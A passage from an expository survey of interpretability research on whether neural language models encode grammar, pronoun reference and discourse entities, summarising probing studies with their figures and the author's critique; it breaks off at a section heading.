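Here $\tilde{C}_t$ is a new value based on the current word and the network's previous state, and the two gates, $f_t$ and $i_t$, are numbers between 0 and 1. If $f_t$ is close to 1 and $i_t$ is close to 0, the unit's value barely changes. A unit that stores the grammatical number of "boy" and then keeps its gates near these values will still have that information when the network reaches the verb, whatever words come between.

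Lakretz and colleagues traced control of the gates largely to a third unit, number 1150. Its activity stays high from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply. Its connections to the two number units are exceptionally strong and push their gates towards the "keep" position. The researchers had found unit 1150 independently, by training a probe to predict how deeply each word sits in the sentence's structure. The unit behaved the same way when a relative clause with its own verb came between the subject and the main verb, which a rule based only on word order would not explain.

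The network also had a cruder system of ten other units, which recorded whether the most recent noun was singular or plural. That is enough for easy sentences. The two long-range units were almost always right even when the model chose the wrong verb, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the cruder units interfered.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already probed the same model for the verb's grammatical number. Their probes of the second layer's memory averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the model went on to choose the right verb, and 65% where it chose the wrong one. This gap in accuracy was present at the subject, before any attractor had appeared.

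They then tested whether the model used this information. They shifted the hidden state slightly just after the subject, to bring the probe's answer closer to the correct one, and let the model continue. The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on real sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense. This shows that the information the probe detected affected the model's choice of verb several words later. The shift isn't a practical way to improve a model, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

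### From agreement to wider tests

Agreement is only one sign of sentence structure. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish structure from the devices that languages use to express it. English mostly uses word order to show who chased whom, while Finnish uses noun endings, so a model might learn one device well and another badly. Researchers have since built larger test collections, such as BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 items each and covers 12 grammatical phenomena. Kulmizev and Nivre warn against reducing such collections to one average score, and the English nonsense sentences are an example of the problem.

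Transformers have replaced LSTMs in most language models, and today's chatbots seldom make agreement errors in ordinary writing. But in 2016, networks that were given only nouns got about 95% of ordinary cases right, so fluent text is little evidence that a model can handle hard cases. Long sentences with several attractors, or relative clauses without "that", are a much better test of a current model.

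### Sentence structure in translation encoders

For translation systems, researchers mostly probed the encoder directly. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, trained systems to translate English into French and German without attention, so the encoder had to pass on the whole sentence in its final state. A probe on the English-to-French encoder told active sentences from passive ones with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for always guessing "active".

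The same probe scored 82.7%, no better than guessing, on a network trained to copy English sentences. That network reproduced its input almost perfectly, so its vectors must have contained the information in some form, but copying had not made it easy to read, as translation training had.

Shi and colleagues also tried to recover whole sentence structures. They froze each encoder and trained a new decoder to write out each sentence's tree, a diagram of its nested phrases. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that were correct with the share of real phrases that the decoder found. The translation encoders scored about 80 out of 100, compared with 59 for the copying network and 90 for a network trained as a parser from the start. The translation scores cover less than half of the test sentences, because the other trees had the wrong number of words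 or were otherwise unusable. A decoder trained on millions of trees is also a very powerful probe, so the 20-point lead over the copying network is better evidence than the score of 80.

In a larger study, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) covered more languages and used a much simpler linear probe. They tested morphology, the grammatical information in a word's form. German "empfängt" ("receives"), for example, is third person, singular and present tense. They also used the probe to predict the relation between pairs of grammatically related words, such as subject or object. The baselines below always choose the most common label for the word or pair.

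| Source language | Morphology, baseline (%) | Morphology, encoder (%) | Relation, baseline (%) | Relation, encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 68.3 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 91.5 |
| Czech | 70.4 | 85.2 | 68.6 | 91.8 |
| Russian | 74.8 | 87.7 | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| French | 84.7 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 94.4 |

The results for relations are very strong, but the task was easier than it sounds because the probe was given the two related words and didn't have to find a verb's subject among several nouns. On morphology, probes on networks trained specifically for that task scored between 89.6% and 95.8%, so the translation encoders held much of this information but not all.

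Morphology was easiest to read in the first layer and usually became a little harder to read in each later one, while relations between words were mostly clearer in the higher layers. *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2017) had earlier found that adding a second layer improved translations but made word forms harder to read.

The 2017 study also compared encoders with decoders by probing them for the parts of speech of Arabic words. The probe scored 89.6% on an encoder with Arabic input and 86.7% on a decoder with Arabic output. Without attention, the encoder's score fell to 74.1% and the decoder's to 85.5%, so attention mattered much more for what the encoder learned about individual words than for what the decoder learned.

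### The effect of the target language

Belinkov and colleagues found in 2017 that translation systems learned more about Arabic word forms when the target language had fewer forms of its own. They trained systems on the same Arabic sentences with different target languages. Arabic morphology was easiest to recover from the system translating into English, which has few word forms, followed by German and then Hebrew, whose morphology resembles that of Arabic. One possible reason is that the system translating into English was better at its task.

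The effect of the target language shrank with more data. *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) used about ten times as many sentences, with English as the source. The choice of target language changed probe accuracy by only about half a point, except for slightly lower scores with Chinese.

Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, asked whether the same holds for larger structures. They trained systems to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, using about 11 million sentences available in all of these languages. Their probes predicted the label of the smallest phrase containing each word and the labels of the next two phrases enclosing it. All five encoders beat a baseline that chose the most common label for each word, and they differed from each other by less than two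 percentage points on each task. The same labels were easy or hard for all five, with correlations above 0.98. The encoders seem to learn English sentence structure from translation itself, whatever the target language.

Chang and Rafferty then compared the 50 sentences on which the probes did best with the 50 on which they did worst. Of the worst 50, 16 left out a form of "to be" or put two noun phrases side by side, as in "Grant, the star baker", while none of the best 50 did. The best sentences had more explicit signals, such as "to" before a verb. Chang and Rafferty conclude that the encoders depend on such signals, much as the 2016 agreement network depended on "that". Length may explain part of the difference, since the worst sentences averaged 21.7 words and the best 9.3. If the conclusion is right, the encoders may have trouble with pronouns like the "She" that could be Maria or Elena,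 where no word in the sentence marks the answer.

### Tags for word meaning

The 2018 study by Belinkov and colleagues also went beyond grammar by using 66 semantic tags, which mark differences in meaning that parts of speech don't. In "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", "herself" is a pronoun both times, but it has one tag when reflexive and another when it adds emphasis. The two uses have different Spanish translations, so distinguishing them can help a system translate correctly.

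The table shows average accuracy across the five target languages. The encoders had four layers above the context-free word vectors of layer 0.

| Source of the prediction | Part of speech (%) | Semantic tag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest tag for each word | 91.95 | 82.0 |
| Layer 0 | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| Layer 1 | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| Layer 4 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Layer 1, encoder reading in both directions | 93.3 | 91.3 |
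| Layer 4, encoder reading in both directions | 92.8 | 91.9 |

The left-to-right encoders were no better at tagging parts of speech than a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. Chang and Rafferty's encoders, which also read left to right, fell slightly below that baseline. The encoders clearly beat it on semantic tags, so they were using context to identify what kind of meaning a word had. The average gain from layer 1 to layer 4 was only 0.4 points, or 0.6 with encoders that read in both directions, though Belinkov and colleagues conclude that higher layers are better at semantics. The clearest improvement was in words and punctuation that link parts of a sentence, such as "because" introducing a clause.

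The semantic tags classify words by kind of meaning, not by which person or thing they refer to, so the semantic result isn't evidence about reference. In "Maria visited Elena in the hospital", both names get the tag for a person. If the next sentence were "She brought flowers", a probe could tag every word in both sentences correctly without any information about which woman "she" refers to.

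## Do language models' hidden states link a pronoun to the right antecedent?

Language models' hidden states link pronouns to the right antecedents to some extent, although Sorodoc and colleagues had expected their probes to find only grammar. They also concluded that the models were much better at grammar than at reference. That may well be true, but their numbers don't establish it, because they measured the two in different ways.

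### Pointing to an antecedent

Sorodoc and colleagues compared two language models: AWD-LSTM, a recurrent network with 126 million parameters, and TransformerXL, a transformer with 151 million. Both had learned from the same Wikipedia text, and both read from left to right. The transformer predicted text better, with a perplexity of 24 against 33. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.)

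Sorodoc and colleagues took their pronouns from OntoNotes, a corpus with hand-annotated coreference chains. They kept narrative text, such as news and magazine articles, and left out conversations because the files didn't show where one speaker's turn ended. They used every pronoun that had an antecedent in the previous 60 tokens. They also swapped the corpus's usual training and test sets, which left 4,949 pronouns for training the probe and 45,665 for testing it. This gave the probe less opportunity to memorise and put more rare cases in the test set. With the usual split, accuracy was about 3% higher and the patterns were the same.

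For each pronoun, the probe had to pick one token in the window. Any token from an earlier mention in the same chain counted as correct. In the passage about Yeping Wang, the "She" of "She studied in Shanghai" has two correct answers, "Yeping" and "Wang". The next "she" has three, because the earlier "She" also counts.

Let $h_i$ be the last-layer hidden state of word $i$ in the window, and $h_t$ that of the pronoun. The probe transforms each vector, compares each candidate with the pronoun, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

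$$o_i = \operatorname{ReLU}(W h_i + b), \qquad s_i = o_i \cdot o_t, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dot product $o_i \cdot o_t$ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_i p_i^{*} \ln \frac{p_i^{*}}{p_i}$$

The target $p_i^{*}$ is $1/k$ for each of the $k$ correct tokens and zero for the rest, which add nothing to the sum.

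Suppose the window contains only "Yeping", "Wang" and "was", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The target is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the loss is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.665} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.245} \approx 0.21$$

The probe gets this item right, since it gives a correct token the highest probability. The loss isn't zero because it gives one correct token a higher probability than the other. If the second and third tokens had been the correct ones, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.21.

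The pronoun and the candidates go through the same transformation, so the probe selects words that resemble the pronoun. An earlier "she" is likely to resemble a later one whoever the two refer to, so the probe can easily score well by matching repeated pronouns.

| Way of choosing | LSTM (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest annotated mention | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Token with the same form as the pronoun | 61.3 | 61.3 |
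| Most similar hidden state, no training | 41.7 | 48.5 |
| Trained probe | 64.8 | 75.9 |

The two rules at the top don't use a model, so their scores are the same in both columns. The LSTM probe beat the better rule by only 3.5 points, while the transformer probe beat it by 14.6. Without a trained probe, similarity between hidden states mostly reflected things other than coreference. The LSTM's vector for a pronoun was closest to the vector for the preceding word in 27.8% of cases, and the transformer's in 16.4%.

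Neither rule combines agreement with recency, so 61.3% is a weak baseline. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested a better rule on a dataset drawn from the same corpus. The rule picks the nearest mention with the same wording, or failing that the same main word, or failing that the same number, gender and person. It found a correct antecedent for 70% of pronouns, compared with 47% for matching the main word alone and 29% for taking the nearest mention. The texts and scoring differ too much to compare that 70% directly with the transformer probe's 75.9%, but a good rule of this kind might well have come close to the transformer probe and beaten the LSTM probe.

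### Agreement in number

The probes had clearly learned grammar. With the transformer, 92.6% of the chosen tokens belonged to some coreference chain, and about 95% of those were pronouns, names or parts of noun phrases. The probe usually chose an earlier pronoun, and it was most accurate when it did (82.6%, compared with 62.3% for words in ordinary noun phrases).

When the probe chose a noun or a name, Sorodoc and colleagues checked whether it matched the pronoun in number:

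| Pronoun | Chosen word | Share of choices, LSTM (%) | Share of choices, transformer (%) | Choices that were correct, transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 97.7 | 98.7 | 76.0 |
| Singular | Plural | 2.3 | 1.3 | 36.7 |
| Plural | Singular | 35.5 | 27.5 | 53.1 |
| Plural | Plural | 64.5 | 72.5 | 72.3 |

The 98.7% agreement is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how many of the available nouns were singular. If 90% were, a probe that ignored grammatical number would still choose a singular noun for 90% of singular pronouns.

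Comparing singular and plural pronouns avoids most of this problem. A probe that ignored grammatical number would choose singular nouns about equally often for both. The transformer probe chose them for 98.7% of singular pronouns and 27.5% of plural ones. That difference is too large for the base rate to explain, even if passages containing "they" also contain more plural nouns. Just over half of the singular choices for plural pronouns were correct, since "them" can refer to a singular noun such as "the audience".

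### Gender by default

A model can also produce a pronoun of the right gender without linking it to anyone. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) studied this in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, using the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. They measured how much each earlier word contributed to the model's choice of pronoun after openings such as "The monk liked the nun, because", where "he" and "she" are both acceptable, so the choice can't be marked right or wrong.

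They split every hidden state into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen phrase, such as "the nun", and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. The score of each possible next word then splits in the same way:

$$z = D\beta + D\gamma + b$$

The matrix $D$ converts hidden states into word scores. The constant $b$ is fixed for each word, regardless of context. Its value was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". That difference alone makes "he" about five times as likely as "she" ($e^{1.66} \approx 5.3$), while "he" was nearly four times as common in the training text.

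The contributions went in the expected direction. Words for women raised the score of "she" relative to "he", and words for men did the reverse, though less strongly, since "he" needed less support. Jumelet and colleagues then counted how often the model preferred "he", with 500 sentences in each condition:

| Subject and object | "He" preferred, clearly gendered nouns (%) | "He" preferred, stereotyped jobs (%) |
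|---|---|---|
| Man, man | 100 | 100 |
| Man, woman | 58.6 | 94.6 |
| Woman, man | 37.0 | 88.8 |
| Woman, woman | 1.2 | 84.6 |

With nouns such as "king" and "bride", the model followed the gender of the people mentioned and slightly favoured the subject. With jobs, it nearly always preferred "he", even when people associate both jobs with women, such as nurse and housekeeper. A correct "he" is therefore weak evidence that this model had linked the pronoun to a man, while "she" is better evidence of a link because something in the text must have overcome the model's default to "he".

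Frequency doesn't fully explain such defaults. The same model also defaulted to singular verbs, although the plural forms of the tested verbs were more than five times as common in its training text.

I think Jumelet and colleagues go too far in describing the model as successfully resolving the pronouns in their experiment. Matching gender was enough when the sentence had one man and one woman. When it had two women, the method could show that "she" drew on words for women, but not which woman "she" referred to.

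### When agreement doesn't settle it

To see how the probes handled competing candidates, Sorodoc and colleagues grouped the test pronouns by whether the window contained a pronominal distractor, another pronoun with a different referent.

| Pronominal distractors in the window | Share of test items (%) | LSTM (%) | Transformer (%) | Random pronoun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 74.9 | 81.8 | 100 |
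| At least one | 74.1 | 61.3 | 73.8 | 32.0 |
| One of the same number | 37.2 | 55.7 | 65.3 | 26.6 |
| One with the same form | 10.3 | 39.7 | 49.1 | 20.3 |
| One of the same gender | 4.8 | 40.9 | 48.6 | 15.7 |

The last column gives the expected accuracy of picking one of the window's pronouns at random. With no distractors, it is 100% because every pronoun in the window is a correct answer.

The same-gender row, which covers about 2,200 pronouns, is closest to the problem of Maria and Elena. The transformer probe was right slightly less than half the time, but it was three times as accurate as random choice. A probe that had learned only agreement could not have reached that accuracy.

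The probe might have relied on position, though. People usually refer to whoever they mentioned last, so picking the nearest "she" would probably score well above the 15.7% from random choice. Sorodoc and colleagues don't report how well that rule does on these items. The random baseline also leaves out nouns and names, which the probe could choose and which were sometimes correct. So I would treat the gap between 48.6% and 15.7% as an upper limit on the evidence for reference in this test.

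Some evidence suggests that the transformer probe does not rely on recency alone. In 74.2% of cases it chose a token further back than the nearest correct mention. When only a tenth of the mentions in the window were correct, its accuracy on most pronouns was still between 60% and 80%.

The exception was "it", which can refer to an event as well as a thing. In one test passage, a Mr. Gonzalez suspects somebody of trying to influence a witness and says that he won't tolerate "it". The word refers to the attempt, which the passage describes with a verb rather than a noun. About 18% of the probe's failures on "it" involved references to verbs like this, compared with less than 2% of its successes.

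Nouns could also cause the probe to make errors. In one passage, Peter is in a yard when a girl who serves the high priest arrives and sees "him". The probe failed to link "him" to Peter. The researchers suspect that the word "priest" caused this error, which few readers would make because the priest isn't in the yard.

### Two pronouns, one person or two

Sorodoc and colleagues built another probe to get away from the search for a nearby antecedent. It takes two pronouns from anywhere in a document and measures how similar their hidden states are after a learned linear transformation. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. In training, each coreferring pair $(x, y)$ is matched with a pair $(x', y')$ from different chains, and the loss is

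$$L = 1 - \cos(o_x, o_y) + \cos(o_{x'}, o_{y'})$$

If the coreferring pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the other pair 0.6, the loss is 0.7. Training lowers the loss by making the vectors in the coreferring pair more similar and those in the other pair less similar.

The researchers then compared only pairs of identical pronouns, such as two instances of "she", and grouped the pairs by how far apart the pronouns were in the text. At the same distance, two pronouns consistently had more similar hidden states if they referred to the same person than if they referred to different people. After training, this difference was much larger in the transformer than in the LSTM.

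This is the study's best evidence for reference, because neither the form of the pronoun nor the distance between the two mentions can explain it. But other differences could. Two mentions of one person may be more likely to fall within the same quotation or to have the same grammatical role, and the comparison doesn't control for either. The researchers attribute the result to the coherence of what a text says about one person. If they are right, a pronoun's vector may reflect what the surrounding text is about and identify the person only indirectly.

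The signal was also too weak to separate people across a whole document. Sorodoc and colleagues measured this with the silhouette coefficient. For each pronoun, let $a$ be the average distance to the other pronouns in its chain, measured between vectors, and $b$ the average distance to those in the closest other chain. Then

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

If $a$ is 0.20 and $b$ is 0.25, $s$ is 0.2. By convention, an average below 0.25 counts as no result. The trained transformer probe averaged 0.03 and the LSTM probe 0.02. In the 948 documents where at least two chains shared a pronoun, the transformer score was 0.01. Even in the 194 documents where no two chains shared a pronoun, the transformer score was only 0.16.

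The two results are compatible because similarity drops steeply with distance. Two mentions of Maria a page apart have less similar vectors than a mention of Maria and a nearby mention of Elena. So these hidden states don't contain a stable label for each person, at least not one that a linear transformation of the last layer can recover.

### Is grammar really ahead of reference?

Sorodoc and colleagues' paper has two different abstracts. The one in the paper itself gives the original hypothesis and reports that, contrary to it, the models capture reference "to some extent". The one on the paper's page in the publisher's archive omits the hypothesis, reports that the models are more successful with grammar, and mentions only "traces" of reference. A reader who saw only the archive version could easily conclude that the models capture grammar but not reference.

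Both abstracts rank grammar above reference, but the study doesn't measure the two on a common scale. The 98.7% is the share of choices that match a singular pronoun in number, a feature with only two values. The 48.6% is the share of difficult pronouns for which the probe found a correct token among 60. A model could encode reference as well as it encodes number and still produce figures like these.

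Edge probing allows a fairer comparison of grammar and reference because it uses the same kind of classifier and the same score for both. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict either how two marked phrases were grammatically related or whether they referred to the same thing. They ran each task on context-free word vectors and then on a model's hidden states. The scores are F1, out of 100.

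| Model | Grammatical relation | Coreference, OntoNotes | Coreference, Winograd-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 75.0 → 83.6 | 72.9 → 79.2 | 52.1 → 54.3 |
| ELMo | 80.4 → 93.9 | 75.3 → 84.0 | 54.3 → 53.5 |
| GPT | 77.7 → 94.1 | 71.8 → 86.3 | 51.7 → 53.8 |
| BERT-large | 80.2 → 95.4 | 75.7 → 91.4 | 53.0 → 61.4 |

CoVe comes from the encoder of an English-to-German translation system, and the others are language models. ELMo's use of context closed 69% of the gap between the word vectors' score and a perfect score on grammatical relations, but only 35% on coreference. For BERT-large, the figures were 77% and 65%. BERT-large also gained slightly more points on OntoNotes coreference (15.7) than on grammatical relations (15.2), so Tenney and colleagues' conclusion that context helps mainly with syntax fits ELMo well but BERT-large less well.

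OntoNotes pairs are often easy, since many share a word or can be ruled out by agreement. The Winograd-style sentences remove these clues. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", both nouns are plural, and only the meaning shows that "they" are the characters. On these sentences, the three smaller models scored close to the word-vector baseline. BERT-large showed the first sign of progress, averaging 61.4, with a margin of error of about six points and individual runs from the mid-50s to the high 60s. Models of this generation encoded reference much less well than grammar when agreement couldn't help.

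Sorodoc and colleagues may have underestimated how well language models encode reference, because they read only the last layer, which is specialised for predicting the next word. Tenney and colleagues found that a learned mixture of all layers worked better than the top layer joined to the word vectors. For BERT-large, the mixture raised the Winograd-style score from 53.8 to 61.4 and the OntoNotes score from 89.6 to 91.4.

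A companion study, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), traced where in BERT each kind of information becomes available. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, the roles of participants in an event, and then coreference. Adding the last one or two layers sometimes lowered a probe's score. For many tasks, a probe could classify most examples using only the first seven of the 24 layers, which the study attributed to shortcuts. The average depth at which a task is solved can therefore hide a mixture of easy and hard examples.

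The other handicap was that both models read left to right, so they computed the vector for "She" before reaching the deciding words, "had brought flowers". Nobody measured how well people can choose an antecedent from only the words up to "She", and the best achievable score on same-gender cases could be far below 100%.

Another objection is that the probe's accuracy may overstate what the hidden states encode, because the probe itself learned from nearly 5,000 labelled pronouns. Training raised accuracy by 23 points for the LSTM and 27 for the transformer. Sorodoc and colleagues take this to mean that the information was easy to extract, but some of the gain could come from the probe learning how pronouns usually behave in news text. They did not run a control task or test an untrained network, which could have distinguished these explanations.

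### Attention without a trained probe

Clark and colleagues avoided this objection by not training anything. For each of the 144 attention heads in the smaller version of BERT, they checked which word the head weighted most heavily from each mention. One head, the fourth in layer 5, gave its largest weight to a correct antecedent 65% of the time.

| Method | All mentions (%) | Pronouns (%) | Names (%) | Other nouns (%) |
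|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule combining wording, agreement and distance | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| BERT's best head | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

BERT was trained without coreference labels, so it must have learned the pattern from its ordinary training on text. The researchers used labels to pick the best of 144 attention heads, but choosing one head allows far less fitting to the data than training a probe does.

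The head's accuracy doesn't settle whether the model encodes reference, though, because the combined rule scored higher on every type of mention, including pronouns, and the head could be doing something close to what the rule does. Clark and colleagues didn't report a separate score for pronouns with two equally suitable candidates.

### Larger and newer models

Edge probing has carried over poorly to current models. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, repeated the OntoNotes coreference task and got 89.1 for BERT, 86.7 for T5 and 80.2 for Llama-3-8B, which is many times larger than BERT. (They averaged F1 over the two labels, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Tenney and colleagues.)

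The method seems at least partly responsible for Llama's lower coreference score, so the score doesn't show that Llama encodes less about coreference. Zhou and colleagues used a version of Llama that other researchers had adapted to read in both directions, and they represented each phrase by its first token alone ("the" for "the interview", for example). Llama matched BERT on grammatical relations between single words (58.8 against 57.5) but scored much lower on classifying names (69.6 against 85.9), which often run to several tokens.

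Recent work has mostly moved from probes to interventions, because a model may not use the information a probe can read. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) could read two characters' traits from a single token in Qwen3-32B, but the model answered factual questions using only the information about the character being described at that token.

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, found a head in Qwen3-1.7B much like the one in BERT. In "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", it links "her" to "Mary" and "he" to "John". When the researchers replaced the head's output with the output it gives when "her sister" is changed to "her bike", the probability of "them" as the next word changed by around 25%. The model therefore uses this head when it chooses a pronoun. But changing "sister" to "bike" affects whether the two things John saw form a natural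 group. It doesn't affect who "he" is, so the evidence that the head tracks who is who still comes from its attention pattern. Dang and colleagues also say that the mechanism may not be unique to coreference.

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) introduced a behavioural test that checks more directly whether a model tracks who a pronoun refers to. A text says "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day", and the model must later use "they" for the technician again. This is easy for models until a sentence about someone else intervenes, such as "The customer felt energetic; she had slept deeply." Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy by 34%, while people made almost no errors.

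Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the cause in ten models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They considered three mechanisms: retrieving the pronoun that the text had tied to the technician, repeating the most recent pronoun, and falling back on the stereotype that technicians are men. In the six smaller models, they searched the hidden states for directions corresponding to each mechanism, copied those directions from one text into another, and checked whether the predicted pronoun changed accordingly. All three mechanisms had some effect in every model. The directions for recency were distinct, but those for retrieval and stereotype overlapped heavily.

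Trinley and colleagues then combined recency, stereotype and retrieval to predict each model's choices, scoring the match from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical predictions. The combination scored between 0.915 and 0.995. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing retrieval left the score at 0.915, while removing both recency and stereotype lowered it to 0.700. From results like these, they conclude that recency and stereotype matter most for predicting the models' choices.

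For some models, the numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Retrieval alone scored 0.949 for Llama-3.1-8B, recency alone 0.966, and all three together 0.970. Such similar scores for rival explanations give little evidence about which one is right. The study also used texts built from templates, with at most one distractor sentence, and left out models trained to reason step by step, which make different mistakes on this task.

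## Do language models keep track of entities across a text?

A reader of the story about Maria and Elena links "she" to a name, and also registers that there are two women and some flowers, and that Elena is at home by Friday. Whether language models do the same depends heavily on the test. In studies from 2022 and 2023, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, made basic errors about which things a text had introduced and where they were. In a 2026 study, a model with 410 million parameters matched human readers on short stories about objects moving between containers. The small model has no component designed for tracking entities, so most of the difference must come from the tests.

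### Entities that a sentence does not introduce

"John owns a dog" introduces a dog, so "It has a red collar" can follow. After "John doesn't own a dog", the same sentence is odd because there is no dog for "it" to refer to. Grammatical agreement doesn't distinguish the two cases, because "it" agrees with "a dog" in both. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, used this contrast to test GPT-3 and four sizes of GPT-2. They also tested "managed to" against "failed to", "baked a cake" against "wants to bake a cake", and "I know that" against "I doubt that".

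A continuation can be more probable after one context than another for reasons unrelated to dogs. Schuster and Linzen therefore compared a referring continuation $R$ ("It has a red collar") with a continuation $N$ that fits either context ("It is not a big deal"). For each context $C$ they computed

$$r(C) = \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid C) + P(N \mid C)}$$

and checked whether $r$ was higher when the context introduced the entity. It was higher for almost all items in three of the four contrasts. "Know" and "doubt" gave results near chance, but people were inconsistent on those items too. Some accepted "It is very noisy at night" after "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", presumably because they took the noise as a reason for the doubt.

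A model could pass this test just by learning that negation often comes before an "it" that refers to nothing. The next experiment removed that shortcut by putting two nouns in each context, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat." The model had to prefer "The dog follows him wherever he goes" to the same sentence about the cat. The models usually did better than chance but much worse than people, who got almost every item right.

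The models were also inconsistent. Each item came in four versions, which swapped the two nouns and the order of the positive and negative halves. For 52.3% of items, the smallest GPT-2 preferred the same noun in all four versions, whichever animal John owned. GPT-3 did this for only 7%.

Schuster and Linzen also had the two largest models continue the texts with a sentence starting with "The". In 21.1% of cases, GPT-3 referred to something that didn't exist, compared with 22.3% for GPT-2 XL. After a sentence in which Chris knitted a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 continued with "The bag is not stuffed." GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, so the increase in size did little to reduce this error.

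In *LIEDER*, Zhu and Frank (2024) tested whether newer models, including Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, track how many entities a text introduces. "The dog is very cute" is odd after "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too" because the text has introduced two dogs. The models almost always gave "The dog is very cute" a higher probability when the context had introduced one dog than when it had introduced none. They were much less reliable at giving it a higher probability after one dog than after two, and within the Llama 2 family, larger models did worse on one version of this comparison.

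A model could fail here because it hasn't learned that "the dog" requires a single dog, or because it treats the two mentions of "a dog" as the same animal. Zhu and Frank favour the second explanation because models did better when the text made it explicit that the dogs were distinct. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than it could be, because they compared the same continuation across contexts without a control continuation like $N$.

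### New and already mentioned entities

A text also has to show whether a phrase introduces something or refers back to it. In a news report about researchers who isolated "a plant gene", "The gene" in the next sentence refers to something the reader already knows about. Loáiciga, Beyer and Schlangen (2022), in *New or Old?*, trained probes to make this distinction on English texts with hand-annotated entities. They studied Transformer-XL, the design Sorodoc and colleagues had tested on pronouns.

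The probe received either the main word of a phrase ("gene") or the whole phrase ("the gene"). Some versions could also use the earlier text.

| Basis for the decision | Main word (% correct) | Whole phrase (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "new" | 58 | 60 |
| Pronouns and phrases with "the" are old | 65 | 71 |
| Context-free vectors, phrase only | 73 | 78 |
| Context-free vectors, with earlier text | 76 | 82 |
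| Hidden states, phrase only | 87 | 85 |
| Hidden states, with earlier text | 87 | 87 |

A probe reached 87% accuracy using only the hidden state of the main word, so the model had already combined that word with information from the context. Some of that information is probably just the article, "a" or "the". When both probes could use the whole phrase and the earlier text, the advantage of hidden states shrank from 11 points to 5. The remaining 5 points are better evidence that the model encodes whether an entity has appeared before.

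Loáiciga and colleagues then gave the probes whole sentences and had them find the entities as well as classify them. When the probes had to find whole phrases, the simplest scored only 0.51 F1 and a more powerful one scored 0.66. They conclude that finding entities is hard for the model. But this task requires the exact boundaries of phrases such as "a plant gene that prevents the production of pollen", and a probe that misses the last few words fails even if the model represents the gene well. When the probes had to find only the main words, the scores rose to 0.71 and 0.78.

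### Entities that depend on other entities

Sometimes a phrase introduces a new entity that readers can identify only through an earlier one. If an article about Poland mentions "the economy", readers take it to be Poland's economy. Linguists call this bridging. Bridging isn't coreference, because Poland and its economy are different things, and it involves no agreement in number or gender.

*Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models* (Pandit and Hou, 2021) tested bridging inference in BERT by inserting "of" and a blank after a phrase, as in "the economy of ___", and checking which earlier mention BERT ranked as most probable in the blank. When every earlier mention was included, there were 148 candidates on average, so random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

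| Text given to BERT | Correct antecedent (%) |
|---|---|
| The phrase alone | 17.2 |
| The sentence containing the phrase | 22.8 |
| That sentence and the antecedent's sentence | 27.8 |
| The same two sentences with their words shuffled | 10.9 |

BERT got 17.2% right when given none of the article. General associations are enough for many pairs, such as a principal and a school. Adding the relevant sentences raised the score by only about 10 points, and only that gain reflects this particular text. The shuffled version scored lower than the phrase alone, so the gain didn't come simply from having the right words nearby.

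The blank also made some items unfair. "Employees" is the correct antecedent for "one man" in one article, but "one man of employees" is poor English, so a language model gives it a low probability. BERT filled "Only 22% of ___ supported private security patrols" with "police", which makes sense in that sentence, but the article was about a survey of correspondents. RoBERTa-large, the best model in the study, identified 28% of all the antecedents in the corpus, compared with 50% for a system built for bridging. Pandit and Hou call the information in these models substantial, which seems generous given how much of it came from general associations.

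### Reading an entity's state from the hidden states

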